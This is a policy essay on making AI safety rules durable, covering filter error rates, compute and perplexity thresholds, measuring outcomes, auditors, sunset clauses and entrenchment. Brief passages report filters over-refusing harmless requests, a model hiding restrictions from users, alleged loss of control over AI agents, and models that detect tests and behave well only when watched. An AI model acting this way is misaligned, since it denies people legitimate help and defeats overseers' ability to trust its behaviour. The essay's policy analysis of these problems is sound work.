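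Relative figures like these are hard to use in a dispute over a rule. An 85% cut could lower the share of blocked questions from 20% to 3%, or from 2% to 0.3%. Regulators would need the actual rates, reported separately for groups such as health workers and security researchers.

Filters can also make a model worse at permitted work. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer, because its cybersecurity filters interfered with unrelated tasks.

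A false alarm frustrates users less if they get an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal, much as a warning light frustrates a driver less than a truck that slows to a crawl. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can also apply to use Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A law could require both a fallback answer and a route to vetted access, which would help the people most likely to trigger false alarms. But students and independent researchers may find it hard to get approval.

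### Why thresholds in computing power go out of date

The 2023 executive order and New York's RAISE Act both single out models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Lawmakers like this threshold because a developer can calculate before training starts whether a model will cross it, and because small companies can't afford to reach it. But the amount of computation is only a stand-in for how capable, and so how dangerous, a model might be.

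Epoch AI, a research institute, points out that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing, which weakens the link between the two. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds every year, then after three years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using only about 4 × 10^24, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would bring more companies over the threshold. A rule written for a few very large companies could therefore miss dangerous models and burden firms it was never meant for.

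Developers have also turned to reinforcement learning to improve their models. After pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text, they reward it for good results on tasks such as solving problems or writing code. Epoch AI found that its index of the best models' capabilities has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, roughly when developers made this shift and turned to models that reason at length before answering.

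A law could count computing from every stage, but then it would have to define what counts. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to write such a definition for a limit on the computing that companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to escape the limit, and they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that matters. That is sensible for enforcement, but it gives opponents examples of safe projects that the rule covers.

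Thresholds based on test scores also become outdated. On MMLU, a widely used exam of general knowledge, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model that answers correctly can't score much above 93%. A law that applied to models scoring 95% would never have applied to any model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

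### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a different yardstick. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads a passage one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then

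log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N).

Researchers also call this number the loss, and a lower loss means better prediction. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.69 corresponds to two such tokens.

The loss of OpenAI's models on a private sample of the company's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the level at which its models began solving open mathematical problems (The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026). Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which. He wants developers to agree on limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and to cross each one only after reaching a set milestone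 in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He didn't name a first limit or a starting date (Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026).

Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as the basis for a limit, because it measures what the training achieved. A developer that uses a more efficient method to reach the same perplexity with fewer chips is still subject to the limit.

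Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his own company's figures and called loss "an excellent research tool", but objected to using it alone as a limit because it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, yet scored 127 and 149 on a capability index (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Kaplan warned that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

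Pachocki had conceded that his measure misses progress outside pretraining. At his company, OpenAI, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). A perplexity limit set in 2023 would have missed almost all of the progress in between.

The two companies' numbers are also not comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code and they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 130. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.65. Only the second would breach a limit of 0.7.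 Dividing total loss by the number of characters instead, and testing every company's model on the same secret text, would remove this problem.

Other problems would remain. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, so it would appear incapable. Auditors would catch a trick that crude, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from ordinary design choices. Companies could also keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, as part of a wider set of measures, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki did not propose one.

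The speed of change may be a bigger problem for governments than any of these. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. A drop in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one. An agency that needs a year for notice and comment could issue a limit that every leading model had already passed. The acceleration might partly reflect how OpenAI measured it, since its test sample is small, but regulators would be prudent to allow for the possibility that it is real.

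Kaplan has the stronger argument about using loss alone, but his objections are reasons to add other measures rather than to discard loss. A rule could cover any model that crosses a threshold on at least one of three measures: computation used across all stages of training, loss on a shared text, or results on current capability tests. A company that stayed within one threshold would still have to watch the other two, and the regulator could replace a test that was no longer useful without reopening the whole rule. The added complexity would make the rule harder to explain and easier to mock.

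### How anyone would know that a rule had worked

Russell Vought cancelled the software attestations partly because they were "unproven", and their defenders had no figures to answer him with. An AI safety rule would be open to the same criticism. The limits on lead in petrol avoided it because the government had tested the blood of a national sample for lead. Road deaths are nearly as good a measure, because they are hard to hide or redefine and analysts can divide the total by the miles people drove.

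AI incidents are much harder to count. The Rupture Brief reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleges the company lost control of AI agents at least 80 times during testing. Even if that is true, the figure means little without a definition of losing control and the number of tests. Eighty failures in 1,000 tests would be far more worrying than 80 in 10 million.

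Better reporting can also make a successful rule look like a failure. Suppose companies have 100 serious incidents a year and disclose 20 of them. If a new law halves the incidents to 50 and raises the share disclosed to 80%, the public will hear of 40 incidents, twice as many as before.

Test results avoid this problem if the same test is used before and after the rule takes effect. But models can increasingly detect tests, and a model that behaves well only during tests would make a useless rule look effective.

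Near misses checked by outsiders are probably the best evidence available, but companies have commercial reasons to keep the details secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) illustrates this problem. METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and which findings it affected. A legislator still has to take much of the assessment on trust, which makes it hard to use in defending a costly rule.

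Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not help show whether a safety rule works. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, ten years will pass without one about 90% of the time. If a rule halves the risk, that figure rises to about 95%. A decade without a catastrophe would be nearly as likely without the rule as with it, so any proof of benefit has to come from smaller, more frequent events.

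Before a rule starts, a government would therefore need at least a year of data on:

- incidents and near misses under one written definition, with the number of tasks the AI systems carried out
- results from a test that developers have not seen, on the models then in use
- the share of harmless requests that existing filters refuse, and what the filters cost to run
- the protections companies already have, so that the law does not get credit for them.

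An outside body should collect at least part of this from its own random sample, as the government did with blood. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is a start. The company has published figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well it oversees AI agents and how it divides its computing power, and plans to let outside evaluators verify its practices and report incidents. But it chose the measures itself, and other companies may choose different ones. The incident reports that California and New York now require could provide a common baseline for a later, stricter rule if the states publish at least the totals.

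### Which design choices have evidence behind them

The cases most strongly support including a setting that officials can adjust without repealing the rule. The air-bag requirement survived its worst fault because NHTSA could change the crash test, and Anthropic loosened its biology filter without removing it. But adjustment does not always save a safeguard. Officials had softened both the census noise and the truck engine limits before the government banned the noise and proposed to end the limits. A setting can also be loosened until it gives no protection, so each change should come with a published estimate of the protection lost.

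*Putting the burden on a few developers instead of every user* has moderate support. The requirement for interlocks for every driver lasted about a year, while interlocks for convicted drunk drivers remain in use. State AI laws that apply only to the largest developers have fared better than Colorado's, which covered thousands of employers and lenders. But there are also few car makers, and the greenhouse-gas limits on them were undone. Filters also still burden the users who receive false alarms.

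*Trials with affected users* can find faults, but they have not been shown to keep a safeguard from being removed. The census demonstration data led the bureau to reduce a bias, but the ban still followed. A company could test an AI filter by having it mark requests for some weeks without blocking any, and asking nurses, teachers and security staff to review those it would have blocked. This might prevent a later backlash, but that is conjecture.

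The value of *published error rates* is also uncertain, and some evidence counts against publishing them. The openly documented census noise drew far more complaints than secret swapping had. But filter users will notice false alarms even if the rate is unpublished, so secrecy would protect a filter less than it protected swapping. A regulator would do better to set an acceptable error rate in advance, which NHTSA has not yet done for impaired-driver detection.

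The last measure is *a plain account of what the safeguard does*. No case here shows that such an account saved a safeguard, but several show that the lack of one did harm. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 restricted some help with developing advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic had estimated that this affected only about 0.03% of traffic, but it still apologised and made the restriction visible. Concealment can therefore cause trouble even when very few people encounter the safeguard. For a filter as accurate as Anthropic's second version, an honest notice could be short: the filter looks for requests that could help someone make a biological weapon, it wrongly stops about 500 of every million harmless requests, and anyone it stops will be told and can ask for a review.

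## Legal and institutional ways to make AI safety rules last, and the case against them

Even if a law sets sensible error rates for AI filters, it may not last if one official can cancel it overnight. Lawmakers can make a law harder to cancel in several ways, but most of these ways also make a bad rule harder to correct.

### Statutes, expert bodies and independent regulators

The most obvious way to protect a rule is to put it in a statute instead of an executive order. Congress could pass its own version of the reporting duties in Biden's 2023 order. The air bag requirement became much harder to repeal once a 1991 statute imposed it. But a legislature can still replace its own statute, as Colorado's did with its AI Act before the act took effect.

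*Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI governance, finds that rights to challenge AI decisions take longer to establish by statute than by administrative policy, but are then harder to revoke. It concludes that a protection's legal form determines how long it lasts. That is too strong, because the study's own cases include a disclosure measure that began as executive action and survived changes of administration, and the EU statute whose duties lawmakers postponed. Waiting for a statute can also leave people with less protection. Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, and Canadians still rely on a directive that the executive can amend.

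Technical details in a statute soon go out of date, so lawmakers often state a broad duty and let an expert body fill in the rest. Congress did this for car safety in 1966, which is why NHTSA could correct the air-bag test without new legislation. For AI, *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends several linked instruments, such as evaluation standards and reporting duties, rather than one exhaustive statute.

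China has already turned its general rules on generative AI into numerical tests. Under a standard described in *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), a model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. A regulator could tighten either number as filters improve.

The census ban is the main warning against this approach, because there too Congress had left the method to the executive branch. An AI statute could reduce that risk by setting a minimum level of protection and letting the expert body choose only how to reach it. The body would also need to work quickly. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that an American agency certifying AI models would have to revise its criteria often, but that the criteria would probably count as rules subject to notice and comment. Notice and comment would then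 slow every update as well as any reversal.

An independent regulator used to be the standard American way to keep technical decisions away from the president. Its commissioners served fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ended most of this protection, ruling six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the heads of such agencies, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). A second decision that day preserved the independence of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026).

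Congress almost certainly could not shield a new federal AI commission from the president. Lewis found that agencies with such protection lasted longer, but his data come from a time when Congress could grant it. Even then, it did little to preserve particular rules, since the FCC dropped its network-security ruling within a year of a new president taking office. States can still decide how to structure their own agencies. An early version of California's SB 813, a law on AI auditors, would have created a commission for AI standards, but the final law gave the work to an agency that answers to the governor.

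### Who can enforce the rule

If only one official can enforce a law, that official can also suspend it in practice, as Colorado's attorney general did by agreeing to hold off enforcement. Illinois accepted this risk in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of July 2026. The act requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. No other state requires this, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators added an amendment to make clear that private citizens cannot sue under it.

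Private lawsuits would let many people enforce the rules, and no election could stop all of the suits. Some claims would be weak, but a small company might settle them anyway because a trial costs more. A narrower option is to let specified groups sue the government if it drops a safeguard unlawfully. Insurers sued over the repeal of the air bag rule in 1981, but they could show that repeal would cost them money. People whom an AI rule protects from a rare disaster would struggle to show any injury, much like the people whom the census noise protected.

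Liability does not depend on a regulator. Someone injured by an AI system can already sue the developer for negligence under state law, and no federal agency can repeal that law by itself. If insurers paid the claims, they would charge careless developers more and have the same reason to defend safety rules that car insurers had. But Congress can remove the right to sue, as it did in 2005 when it shielded gun makers from most suits over criminal use of their products. Insurers also set prices from past claims, and there are none for a catastrophe that has never happened. Such a catastrophe could cost far more than any developer or insurer could pay. Liability therefore suits frequent harms with a traceable cause better than the dangers that worry AI safety researchers most.

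### Licensed private auditors

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark of Anthropic first proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. They think governments lack the skill to write technical rules for AI, while companies lack the democratic authority to decide how safe it should be. Their scheme divides the work as follows:

1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as high confidence that a model will not help terrorists make a biological weapon.
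2. It licenses several private regulators that can show their methods achieve this outcome.
3. Every developer must hire one of them, and can switch if another is cheaper or more efficient.
4. The government audits the results and suspends or revokes the licence of any regulator that falls short.

The private regulators would compete on cost but not on safety, because all of them would have to reach the same outcome. In the biological-weapons example, a government expert group would decide what counts as "high confidence" and revise its view as attacks on models improve, so a legislature would not have to amend the law each time.

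The scheme could also create defenders, which AI rules mostly lack. Licensed firms would lose their business if the government repealed the requirement, so they would have a reason to lobby to keep it. But their customers would be the companies they judge. Hadfield and Clark give two examples of what happens when governments do not watch such intermediaries: the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the oversight of Boeing before two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed. They concede that their scheme cannot make up for a lack of political will. They also warn that competition among regulators may fail if only two or three companies develop a type of AI, and not many more than that develop the most advanced models.

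Funding from AI companies can already create conflicts of interest for evaluators. In 2026 the evaluator METR investigated a hack of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, using $400,000 worth of AI services that OpenAI paid for, according to Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*. California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, tries to manage such conflicts. By 2028 the state must set criteria for approving "independent verification organizations", which may charge the companies they assess a market rate but may not accept a fee that depends on the result. Under the text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one, and in a lawsuit over harm, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

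Dean Ball, a policy analyst who wants lighter rules, would give companies more in return. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), developers choose whether to join a government-authorised private governance body. Those that join and meet its standards gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. Companies would then want to keep the scheme, which might make it very durable. But if a private body were lax, people harmed by such misuse would have been poorly protected and would also be unable to sue the developer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) similarly warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

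California's version avoids that danger but gives auditors less reason to defend it, because voluntary audits bring them less business than compulsory ones. The Illinois mandate is a better test of whether auditors will lobby for safety rules.

### Parallel rules and international agreement

California, New York and Illinois now have such similar laws on advanced AI that they amount to a national standard in practice, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If Illinois repealed its law, developers would still have to publish a safety framework for the other two states, so they have less reason to lobby for repeal in any one state.

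If each of the three states had a 5% chance of repealing its law each year, and they decided independently, the chance that all three laws would be gone after ten years would be only about 6%. But a single federal override would end all three at once, and a 3% chance of that each year adds up to a 26% chance over the decade. Parallel laws therefore protect well against repeal by one state but hardly at all against Congress.

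The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to override state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that a president cannot do so alone. An agency sometimes can, but only with power that Congress has given it. California's emission rules were more vulnerable than its AI law because they needed a federal waiver, which Congress cancelled.

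An international agreement would stop companies from escaping a rule by moving abroad, and would give other governments a reason to object if one of them dropped it. American pressure on Britain over Apple's backups suggests that such objections can work. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty that would limit how much computing power developers may use to train models. A technical body would review new models, and its findings could lead to changes in the limits and definitions. This addresses outdated thresholds, but a US president could still withdraw from the treaty, as George W. Bush did from the missile-defence treaty on six months' notice.

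Agreement between governments may also take too long. Governments spent 20 years from 1992 trying to harmonise their rules on medical devices and failed, partly because they could not coordinate changes to their own laws. Hadfield and Clark suggest that countries could instead license the same private regulators. A company that hired a regulator licensed in Canada and Japan could then sell in both countries, even if their governments never agreed on a common rule.

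### Between passage and start date

Companies oppose a new rule from the day it passes because they can estimate what it will cost them. Until the rule takes effect, nobody benefits from it, and few companies have spent money on compliance that repeal would waste. Lawmakers changed both Colorado's AI Act and the EU's duties on high-risk systems before they took effect.

Expecting a delay can also help cause one. Suppose preparing for a rule costs a company $1 million if it starts now and $1.3 million if it rushes at the end. If the company thinks there is a 50% chance that lawmakers will cancel the rule, waiting costs it $650,000 on average, so it waits. Other companies do the same, and as the date approaches they can truthfully tell lawmakers they are not ready.

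The history of air bags suggests that a rule is more likely to last if companies have to start complying with part of it early. The 1977 requirement gave companies four years before they had to comply, long enough for a new administration to postpone and then repeal it. The 1984 requirement took effect gradually, and by the time the next president took office, manufacturers were selling cars that met it. The comparison is imperfect, because by 1984 the Supreme Court had ruled against the 1981 repeal, and the same party held the White House until 1993.

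Starting early can also go badly. The seat-belt interlock reached drivers quickly, and they hated it. Lawmakers would do better to start with duties that produce evidence or visible benefits without bothering users, and add the intrusive ones only after trials have exposed their faults.

Illinois has roughly done this. Disclosure to the state and protection for whistleblowers start on January 1, 2027, while safety frameworks and audits start a year later. Legislators had first planned an earlier date. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the extra year gives developers time to build compliance programmes and align them with those for California and New York. Auditors need the time too, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* But the legislature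 will meet in 2027 before anyone has seen an audit. A trial audit that year, without fines, would have given companies and auditors an earlier reason to invest.

### Sunset and review clauses

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Lawmakers can also let a rule continue until someone repeals it, or require published evidence for any change:

| Design | If nobody acts | Who has to act | Main danger |
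|---|---|---|---|
| Lapses unless renewed | The rule ends | Its supporters | A good rule dies through neglect or bargaining |
| Continues unless repealed | The rule stays | Its opponents | An outdated rule survives |
| Changes only with published evidence | The rule stays | Anyone who wants a change, with evidence | Corrections take too long |

Whether a rule has a sunset clause matters a great deal when power is divided. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president each have a 70% chance of supporting an AI rule, independently of one another. With a sunset clause, the rule survives only if all three agree to renew it, which has a 34% chance. Without one, the rule has a 97% chance of surviving, because all three would have to agree to repeal it. If one party controlled all three and they always agreed, the clause would make no difference.

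People who want lighter rules have long favoured sunset clauses. In *Sunrises Without Sunsets*, a 1995 paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, McKinley argued that a law without an end date builds up a narrow group of beneficiaries who keep it in force, while the public never re-examines why it exists. This argument fits farm subsidies well but AI safety rules poorly, because the people who benefit from safety rules are scattered and mostly unaware of them. A sunset clause would therefore be more likely to end a useful rule.

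American states have used sunset clauses since the 1970s. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) reports that these clauses typically end a law or agency after four to twelve years unless the legislature renews it, and that legislative staff or auditors usually review it first. In Texas, a commission holds public hearings and recommends whether to keep, reform or abolish each agency. It reviewed 13 state bodies in 2024 and 2025, and the legislature adopted a substantial share of its recommendations, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026).

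The most thorough test of sunset laws covers the American states from 1963 to 2022. Jones and Quandt compared states that adopted these laws with states that had not yet done so. According to the Archbridge Institute's summary of the study, *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, sunsets on whole agencies brought the most consistent gains in efficiency. Sunsets on individual rules helped only if legislators actually reviewed the rules and let unrenewed ones lapse. Otherwise the dates became "symbolic deadlines". Quandt works for the Cicero Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation. More importantly for AI, government efficiency is not the same as safety, and a state could become more efficient by dropping a protection that worked.

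There is little other evidence. In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) concludes that temporary laws have a "potential political dark side" but work well in certain policy areas. Bar-Siman-Tov (2017) found much theory about sunset clauses as a tool for experiments but very few studies of how legislatures use them.

A useful law can lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about hacking, was due to expire after ten years. It lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 because of a government shutdown, and Congress then revived it only for short periods. The AI bill that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drafted in June 2026 would extend it to 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

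Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would also have required audits of the leading AI companies twice a year, but the three-year limit applied to its restriction on state laws. If Congress did nothing, the states would regain their powers after three years. Companies would therefore have to return to Congress to keep their single national rule, and safety advocates could ask for something in exchange.

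Lawmakers can also require a review without threatening the rule itself. California must regularly revise its criteria for AI auditors as technology changes. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) goes further and proposes treating all AI regulation as provisional, with institutions authorized to adapt it to what they observe. Institutions could also use that authority to weaken the rules, so it is safer to set review dates for thresholds and test methods and keep the basic duty permanent. If the regulator missed a date, the old threshold would stay in force until the regulator set a new one.

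### Whether a legislature should bind its successors

Entrenchment goes further than these designs by making a law deliberately hard for later governments to change. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) describes an entrenching law as an ordinary policy combined with a rule about repealing it. An AI law of this kind might require safety tests for the most capable models and a two-thirds vote in each house to repeal the tests. The two-thirds rule must also apply to its own repeal, or a simple majority could repeal that rule first and then the tests.

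The Supreme Court treats it as settled that one legislature cannot bind the next in this way. Posner and Vermeule want to discard that principle, arguing that entrenchment lets a government make credible promises that people can plan around. An AI company might invest more in safety research, for instance, if it knew that its rivals would still face the same rules in ten years. They also point out that nobody objects to sunset clauses, which also constrain later legislatures by making a law expire unless they renew it.

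Their best argument compares two ways to keep bicycles out of a park. A legislature can ban them and require a two-thirds vote to lift the ban, or it can replace the smooth paths with gravel. Both make it harder for a later majority to bring bicycles back, yet only the first is supposed to be unconstitutional. Levinson and Sachs (2015) likewise find it hard to justify restricting formal entrenchment while allowing changes that have the same effect in practice. Congress could make a physical change like this for AI by requiring safety hardware in every advanced chip, which would cost money to remove once manufacturers had redesigned their factories.

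Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, reply that the Constitution's framers accepted the traditional ban on entrenchment, and that lifting it would let a bare majority pass what amounts to a constitutional amendment. They would generally accept an entrenched law only if passing it took the same supermajority as repealing it. Otherwise, 51 senators could enact an AI rule that 66 later senators could not repeal. Requiring 67 votes at the start would probably screen out the worst ideas. Posner and Vermeule had answered the point about amendments by noting that an entrenched statute, unlike an amendment, cannot change the Constitution, which is true but does not help voters who want the statute repealed.

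The main objection to entrenching AI rules is that voters have a right to change course. They may come to value cheaper medicines or faster research more than the protection, and they should be able to act on that. California has a form of entrenchment that respects this right better than a two-thirds rule. Its legislature cannot repeal a law that voters passed by ballot measure unless the measure allows it or voters agree. A majority of voters can still repeal the law, though organising another vote is slow and expensive.

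Entrenchment could also lock in a mistake. If Congress had entrenched the Clipper chip in 1993, Americans might have kept an unpopular telephone standard with a design flaw. The danger is greater for AI because the technology changes so fast. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says that governments risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act early but leave people exposed if they wait. It supports California's SB 53 partly because the law produces evidence for later rules instead of deciding now what those rules should be.

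A lasting rule may protect established companies as well as the public. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois audit law, while the trade group Chamber of Progress called it "all liability and no standards", according to Gadget Review's *America’s Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*. The two companies' support does not prove that they wanted to burden rivals. But if an audit cost $5 million, it would take 1% of the revenue of a company earning $500 million and 0.01% of the revenue of one earning $50 billion. The law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, which helps start-ups but not a rival just above that threshold.

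This objection is hard to answer, because the same self-interest can also keep a good rule in place. Refiners that had invested in unleaded petrol defended the lead limits partly to stop competitors from undercutting them. A legislature that wants companies to defend a safeguard in this way has to check regularly that they are protecting the safeguard and not just their market share.

### A duty to give reasons

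Lawmakers can slow a reversal without forbidding it by requiring officials to explain it. *State Farm* already imposes such a duty when an agency repeals a rule. An AI statute could be more specific and require an agency, before loosening a safety requirement, to publish test results, estimate how much protection the public would lose, and explain why a smaller change would not be enough. The agency would then have to wait, say, 90 days, so an order like the census ban could not take effect on the day an official signed it. Because agencies are subordinate to Congress, it can impose these conditions without raising the constitutional problem of entrenchment.

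Congress itself is harder to hold to such a duty, since it can cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act without giving reasons. It could exempt AI safety rules from that act, as it has exempted rules on monetary policy. Each house could also require a hearing before it votes on repeal. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a blog post on congressional law, points out that even opponents of entrenchment would not object to every such procedural hurdle. A majority could still change the procedure, but it would have to do so openly.

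A duty to give reasons would also delay the removal of a harmful rule. If a required filter began blocking doctors during an epidemic, they should not have to wait a year for notice and comment. The statute could let the agency suspend a requirement for up to six months while it gathers evidence. The requirement would then return unless the agency had justified the change.

Officials can also publish a poor analysis that supports what they have already decided. The first Trump administration did so in 2018, when it proposed freezing fuel-economy standards. But because the government had to publish its reasoning, outside economists could find the errors, and the final rule stopped short of a freeze.
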